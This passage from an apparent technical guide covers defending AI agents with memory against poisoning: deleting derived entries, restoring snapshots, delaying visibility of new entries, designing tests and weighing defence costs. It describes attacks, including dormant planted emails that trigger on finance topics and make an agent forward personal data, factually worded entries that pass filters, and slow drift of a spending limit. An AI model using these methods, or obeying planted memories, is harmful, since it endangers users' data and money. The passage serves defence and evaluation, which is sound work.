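*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of survival with invented secrets instead of false claims. The researchers gave an agent a secret, had software summarise its memory, and deleted the original record. A single question still recovered the secret in 64% to 68% of cases, but never from a matching agent that hadn't been given it. Deleting or rebuilding every summary that the lineage linked to the record reduced recovery to zero. The summaries were word-for-word copies with complete lineage, so this result is close to the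 best case for an operator.

In another test, the full secret appeared nowhere in memory, but its parts remained in separate entries along with a rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. A text search for a false claim could therefore find nothing even though the agent can still infer the claim from other entries.

Searching by meaning can also miss entries. *MemCut* (2026) found that facts connected through a chain of relationships were usually the hardest to delete, probably because their wording has little in common with the deletion request.

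### How far to follow the lineage

Ameur and colleagues treat everything the model saw when it wrote an entry as a parent. This catches every entry that the deleted text could have influenced through the store, but it also catches many that merely shared a context with it. If a random share p of conversation turns has to go, an entry whose writer saw f turns survives with probability

(1 − p)^f

When p is 1% and f is 130, only 27% of entries survive, compared with 96% when f is 4. Measured losses were similar. Removing 1% of turns erased 73% of derived memories when the agent summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it wrote memories from four turns at a time. The shorter windows also produced better answers, so they are worth considering before any attack. The agent can use the remaining material to regenerate the lost memories, with one model call for each affected session or window.

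*MemLineage* (2026) reduces the number of parents by estimating how much each text influenced the new entry and ignoring weak links. This spares harmless entries, but an attacker who can keep the estimates low can break the chain. When first hiding entries, the wider rule is safer because the operator can check and release them later.

*Stashbird* (2026), a memory system for conversations, keeps a fact if another conversation supports it, and leaves outdated summaries out of searches until it has regenerated them. After poisoning, a false claim would survive if the attacker had also influenced the other conversation. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that these methods depend on lineage, the record of which sources each entry came from, and that many systems lose it when they summarise. An operator without lineage may have to discard every summary written since the bad entry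 arrived.

### Checking that the behaviour has gone

A successful deletion message shows only that the store removed a record. The operator should repeat the original task and several reworded versions, each in a new session, and check the agent's actions as well as its answers. In the example, the agent should phone the supplier before paying any new account, even if the web page never mentioned that supplier.

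Automatic checks can miss leaks. In one of Saleh and colleagues' tests, the scoring program recorded no leaks from two models, although their replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases, because it checked the wrong part of the reply. An operator's check could have the same flaw, so someone should read a sample of the full outputs and tool calls.

Blocking the claim from returning also helps, but a filter that matches exact text is weak protection. The filter Saleh and colleagues tested stopped the agent from saving the secret again in its original form, but it didn't affect what was already in memory and wasn't designed to catch other wordings.

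### Restoring a snapshot or deleting selected entries

| | Restoring a snapshot | Deleting selected entries |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A copy older than the first planted entry | A list of the planted entries and everything derived from them |
| Genuine material lost | Everything added since the copy | Only what is on the list |
| Poison that can remain | Anything planted before the copy | Anything the tracing missed |

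In the web page example, a snapshot from 1 April would bring back the page and both summaries, so the operator would need one from 1 March or earlier. If the store gains 200 entries a day, restoring the 1 March snapshot on 10 April would lose about 7,800 entries, and all but four of them may be harmless. Selective deletion is clearly better here, provided the lineage is complete.

Restoring an earlier copy of the store is the better choice when planted entries are numerous, the lineage is missing, or an attacker had direct access to the store. The operator can then reload documents added since that copy from sources not under suspicion. This is fairly simple for a document base if the originals still exist. An agent's own memory is harder to recover, because the operator needs the old session records and has to remove the poisoned material from them before the agent summarises them again.

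Restoring a snapshot can also undo an earlier clean-up. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping a tombstone for each revoked entry, a record that the entry must stay out of searches. The software must apply these tombstones whenever it restores or rebuilds the store, for as long as any copy of the entry exists.

### Delayed visibility for new entries

Clean-up is easier if few searches return a poisoned entry before a check finds it. The deadline that Xu and colleagues set for unchecked entries, which return to searches if they pass later, gives a simple limit:

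time an unchecked entry is searchable ≤ T + δ

T is the deadline and δ is the time the search system takes to hide the entry. With a one-second deadline, δ was at most about 0.43 seconds in 95% of cases in the slower configurations. The timer has to run separately from the checks. In a simulation where the checks fell far behind, entries stayed searchable for about one deadline with a separate timer, but for 50 deadlines when the timer waited in the same queue as the checks.

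The drop from 34 poisoned results to 7, mentioned earlier, came from a test with a one-second deadline in which checks were running late. The number fell to 1 with a deadline of 0.15 seconds and to 14 with a deadline of two seconds. When the checks kept up, the deadline made no difference. These tests used 600 forum posts and six planted texts. They counted search results and did not measure the answers or actions that might follow.

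However, genuine entries can disappear too. During the backlog, all six new harmless entries in each test reached the deadline before their checks finished. Five of them returned before the test ended, after a typical gap of 5.3 seconds. Holding every entry back until it passes avoids these gaps but causes the six-second delay already described.

A deadline also doesn't fix a faulty check. The detector in the paper caught 125 of 128 planted texts of the kind it was designed to catch, but only 4 of 64 when the attacker added natural-sounding text. It also wrongly rejected 65 of 320 harmless entries. Every poisoned entry that passed was still searchable when the test ended.

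Leaving unchecked entries visible for a short time may be acceptable for an assistant that summarises news. For an agent that makes payments, a single poisoned search result can cause a loss, so new entries should stay hidden until they pass the check. If a person does the checking, a one-second deadline has almost no benefit, because nearly every entry would disappear long before anyone had read it.

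## Testing the defences and counting their cost

After adding filters, labels or a visibility deadline, an operator needs to know whether the agent is safe enough to rely on and still useful. The operator can't determine either from published figures, because results change with the model, the memory software and the contents of the store. The operator therefore has to test the whole agent with its defences on.

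### Why a low attack rate can mislead

Memory poisoning can fail simply because the agent or its memory works poorly. In the test by Sunil and colleagues, the scoring system that rejected all 23 candidate entries blocked the useful ones along with the attacks. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, planted entries steered an agent using the memory system MemoryOS and Llama 3.1 8B in only 42% of tests, against an average of about 60%. However, that agent often couldn't carry out the user's request at all.

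A test should therefore report the utility retained alongside the attack success rate:

utility retained = tasks completed with the defence / tasks completed without it

Both counts come from runs without an attack. FIDES, for example, lowered completed tasks from 84% to 50%, so it retained about 60%.

This ratio can flatter a memory defence, because an agent can do many tasks without any memory. Suppose it completes 80% of tasks normally, 45% with the defence and 40% with its memory switched off. The utility retained is 45/80, or 56%, but the defence has destroyed most of what the memory was for:

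memory benefit retained = (45 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 12.5%

In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues measure task completion and recall separately. They count how many tasks pass the benchmark's checks, and in runs that begin with a long history, they also ask the agent a question it has to answer from those old conversations.

The choice of success measure also matters. In *Sell Me This Stock*, eight models gave financial advice over 23 turns, once with clean market data and once with manipulated data. The usual quality score hardly changed, but 65% to 99% of turns contained recommendations that didn't suit the user's stated risk tolerance. The score measured general relevance, and a risky share can be as relevant as a safe one. A test of the invoice agent would have the same flaw if it counted every invoice paid on time as a success, regardless of which account received the money.

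### A test that would justify relying on the agent

1. Start with a store like the one the agent will really have, including a long harmless history. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, warn that harmless memories from earlier tasks can affect an agent's behaviour on later, unrelated ones. Without a control run that has the same history and no planted text, a tester could blame an attack for that change.
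2. Run the agent with and without the defence, with and without an attack, and once with no memory. Keep the model and everything else the same.
3. Send planted text through every write path in the inventory, and record separately whether the agent stored it, retrieved it and acted on it. Put some entries straight into the store too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored false memories but often acted on those that researchers had placed there, which a test of storage alone would have missed.
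4. Spread the test over many sessions. Leave out the session in which the agent first reads the planted text, as Yang and colleagues do, since harm in that session is ordinary prompt injection.
5. Include harmless material from untrusted sources, such as a moved deadline or a supplier's real change of bank, and word some of it as closely as possible to the attacks. A defence that blocks the real notice along with the false one has recognised a type of message and can't tell which is true.
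6. Include attacks split across several entries, because *MemPoison* found that checks at the time of writing admit records that become harmful only in combination.
7. Give an adaptive attacker full knowledge of the defence and a stated number of attempts. Measure the final success rate on tasks that the attacker didn't practise on.

The number of trials limits how low an attack success rate a test can establish. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After a hundred failed attacks, for example, it could still be about 3%.

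In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) come close to this design, testing an email assistant with four kinds of memory. A planted email lies dormant until the user mentions finance, health, tax, identity or a legal matter, then leads the agent to forward the user's message to the attacker. An automated attacker knows the system prompt, the tools and the type of memory, but not the model's parameters. It revises its email for up to 40 rounds against each defence in a practice environment, and the researchers measure success in a separate one. They count an attack as successful only if all the personal details in the message reach the attacker.

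Without a defence, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% with GPT-5-mini, even after 100 harmless sessions. Four defences reduced the success rate to between 0% and 5% in most configurations, and the strictest reduced it to 0% in all of them.

How much utility a defence removed depended on what users asked the assistant to do, so Das and colleagues measure utility separately for tasks that need different capabilities. A single average would hide these differences. Suppose a defence preserves every task that relies on the user's own words but breaks every task that relies on a remembered email. A user for whom 90% of tasks are the first kind would keep 90% of the utility, while someone who mostly deals with correspondence might keep 20%.

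### How many alarms are real

For a detector, the daily cost depends mainly on false alarms. Suppose the agents in a company make 20,000 writes a day, 20 of them poisoned, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Poisoned | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | about 200 | about 218 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 19,780 | about 19,782 |
| All writes | 20 | 19,980 | 20,000 |

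Only 18 of the 218 alarms, or 8%, are real. At five minutes each, the alarms would take a reviewer 18 hours a day.

Improving recall hardly helps, since even perfect recall would add only two real alarms. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 20 false alarms, so nearly half of all alarms would be real. But by the same 3/n rule, confirming a rate that low would require testing the detector on 3,000 harmless entries without a single false alarm.

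The operator can also run the detector only on entries from untrusted sources. If these make up 4,000 of the daily writes and include all 20 poisoned ones, the detector raises about 40 false alarms instead of 200, and 31% of alarms are real. This benefit disappears if poisoned text arrives through a channel the operator trusts, as it did with the "Summarize with AI" links.

Some operators will let the software block flagged entries without review. They then lose about 200 harmless entries a day, and the damage depends on how often the agent needs them.

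### What defences cost when nobody attacks

In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured that damage for four simple defences. The agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the memory system Mem0, read the first 150 turns of five long conversations from the public LoCoMo collection, then answered 255 questions about them. Bhowmik changed only the defence between conditions and ran each condition three times. None of the conversations contained an attack, so every blocked item was a false alarm.

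| Defence | Change in accuracy, in points | Extra tokens | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for known injection phrases | +0.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Source check that blocks turns not from the user | +0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Model checks each turn before storage | +4.7 | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns |
| Model checks each retrieved memory | +0.6 | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories |
| All four | +4.7 | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories |

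The accuracy figures cover the 200 questions that could be answered from the conversations. The two gains of 4.7 points aren't a benefit of the defences. Blocking one turn changes which memories Mem0 extracts from later turns, so those agents answered from different stores. Scores can change a lot by chance, and one conversation's score moved by 9 points under the source check, which never blocked anything.

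None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, but the test could have missed a small reduction. For the check on retrieved memories, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy ran from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.8.

The accuracy scores also don't show how much this check withheld. It removed at least one memory from the results for 14.9% of questions. An annotator examined 50 of the removals, and Bhowmik decided four unclear cases. Only two of the 50 had any justification in the memory's content. Another 26 removed something relevant to the question, and in three of those the agent lost a correct answer. The model judged each memory without the question or the memory's original conversation. It also judged memories afresh at every retrieval, so it removed the same harmless ones repeatedly. Bhowmik suggests supplying the missing context, which would use more tokens.

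An earlier version of the study reported a loss of 4.4 points for the check on retrieved memories. In that version, the defended and undefended agents ran on different models, and the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points. An operator who upgrades the model and adds a defence in the same week could also blame the defence for a loss that the new model caused.

The defences had small side effects in conversations with a user, but these would probably be larger for an agent that reads emails. LoCoMo doesn't record where each turn came from, so the source check treated every turn as the user's own words and blocked nothing. Li and colleagues tested a strict origin rule on an agent that did read outside material, and the rule withheld most of what users had asked the agent to remember. Bhowmik also cites an AgentDojo result in which a prompt-injection detector's false alarms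 reduced the share of harmless tasks GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

### Poisoning through emails and calendar invitations

*When Agents Remember Too Much* measures attacks and utility on agents that handle outside messages. The researchers adapted five memory systems for an office assistant and ran each on four models. Every agent first built its memory from a simulated five-day week of emails, meetings and calendar events. The researchers then sent it a planted email or invitation, followed by an ordinary request meant to make the agent retrieve the planted memory. They ran each of 16 scenarios five times and restored the clean memory between scenarios.

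Agents stored nearly all the planted texts, and those running on GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash also retrieved about 94% of them. Resistance to one attack was a poor predictor of resistance to another. ExpeL was the system least affected by planted memories, but it obeyed a standard prompt injection 92% of the time, while most of the others almost never did.

PromptArmor, an existing filter run here on a GPT model, detected 85% of planted texts written as commands but only 6% of those written as facts or polite requests. DataFilter, another existing filter, detected neither kind.

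The researchers' own defence, AM-Sentry, has a model score each candidate memory before storage, and ordinary code makes the decision. It offers three levels of strictness. At the middle level, the code calculates

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

and admits the memory if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction has a type score of 1, so its vulnerability is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 and the code rejects it. A description of a workflow scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and passes. A plain fact has a type score of 0, so its vulnerability is zero whoever sent it. If the model rated the false notice about Harlow Paper as an essential but untrustworthy fact, its usefulness would be 0.6 and the agent would store it.

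The middle level still admitted 70% to 84% of factually worded attacks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and at least 71% with GPT-5.4-mini, which fits this weakness.

The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist and rejects anything the model flags as something that could seriously change the agent's behaviour. It admitted an average of 15% of attacks with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which handled the detailed format poorly. AM-Sentry can also screen memories after retrieval. When this screen was combined with the strictest level, fewer than 12% of attacks changed the agent's behaviour on the three stronger models, and 20% did on Llama.

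To measure utility, the researchers asked questions and set tasks based on events from the simulated week, including some in which a deadline or contact had changed. With the memory system A-Mem, the strictest level or the retrieval screen typically lowered the score for matching reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama, even the loosest level blocked many legitimate memories.

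This is a good trade-off against a fixed attack. The researchers didn't test an attacker who knew about AM-Sentry, and they chose its weights by intuition. An adaptive attacker might get many more attacks past it, as happened on Kimi K2.6 with the refined warning that Pulipaka and colleagues tested.

### Slow drift

Each AM-Sentry test included one request after the attack, and Dash and colleagues followed entries into a single later session, but some attacks take longer to show. A University of Calgary study, described by one of its researchers on the technology site Stuff, examined 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each a series of steps by an agent with memory. The attacks were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. Slow drift and backdoor triggers could evade checks on individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions.

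In some trajectories, the agent's behaviour looked worrying, then less so, before the attack took full effect. A tester who stopped at the less worrying stage would have passed a poisoned agent. The article therefore supports testing whole trajectories, but it gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show how many more attacks this would catch.

A check that compares each new value only with the previous one can miss gradual drift. Suppose an agent keeps a note of its spending limit, which starts at £500, and planted messages lead it to raise the limit by 10% each week. A check that flags weekly changes above 15% never raises an alarm, but after ten weeks the limit is £1,297. If the check instead compares each new value with the £500 that a person approved, it raises an alarm in the second week, when the limit reaches £605.

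The order of an agent's actions can also be evidence of poisoning, even when no single action is. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, found that for attacks on some email agents to succeed, the agent had to look up a fact in memory before sending a message. This sequence can be detected only if the agent retrieves such facts through visible tool calls. Hermes, which loads its memory at the start of each session, would leave no such trace.

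### What each layer catches, misses and costs

Operators often combine defences, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If two layers each let through 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 1% get past both. Filters that read text don't fail independently, because a plausible false fact gives them all little to detect. A second layer adds more if it uses different information. In tests by Deshmukh and Das, Mistral-7B caught no coordinated attacks when judging memories one at a time, but checks on who wrote the memories and when caught most of them.

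The figures below come from different attacks, models and stores, so they can't rank the layers.

| Layer | Caught in tests | Missed in tests | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined warning in the prompt (Pulipaka and colleagues) | False memories stored by GPT-5.5 fell from 100% to 1% | 65% stored by Kimi K2.6 after the attacker adapted | No loss of memories that users directly asked for |
| Injection filter before storage (PromptArmor, tested by Dash and colleagues) | 84% of attacks with obvious signals | 57% of plausible facts, records and procedures | 1% of harmless texts flagged |
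| Strictest write policy with retrieval screen (AM-Sentry) | Attack success below 12% on three models | 20% of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B | Typically 0.01 to 0.04 off answer scores with A-Mem |
| Information-flow checks (FIDES) | Policy violations by untrusted data | False text in fields that the policy allows | Completed tasks fell from 84% to 50% |
| Source labels enforced by software (SAFE-Mem) | Attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.6% with GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% of attacks with GPT-4o mini | 2.0% of entries withheld from harmless queries in a shared memory |
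| Hub gate for new entries (Pathak and Sharma) | Every planted hub in the main test | Ten ordinary documents aimed at one query | About 1% of ordinary documents and 86% of natural hubs flagged |
| Clustering of search results (GuardRAG) | Standard PoisonedRAG fell from 77–87% to 2–8% with Llama-2-13B | An average of 16% of retriever-tuned attacks on MS MARCO | 11.4% of harmless passages removed when nobody attacked |
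| Demand detector (Pathak and Sharma) | Every targeted attack in one simulation | None, but no attacker tried to avoid it | 1% false positive rate |
| Tracing after an incident (RAGOrigin) | More than 99% of planted texts | Fewer than 1% | Up to 3% of harmless candidates flagged, and about two seconds per trace on eight graphics processors |
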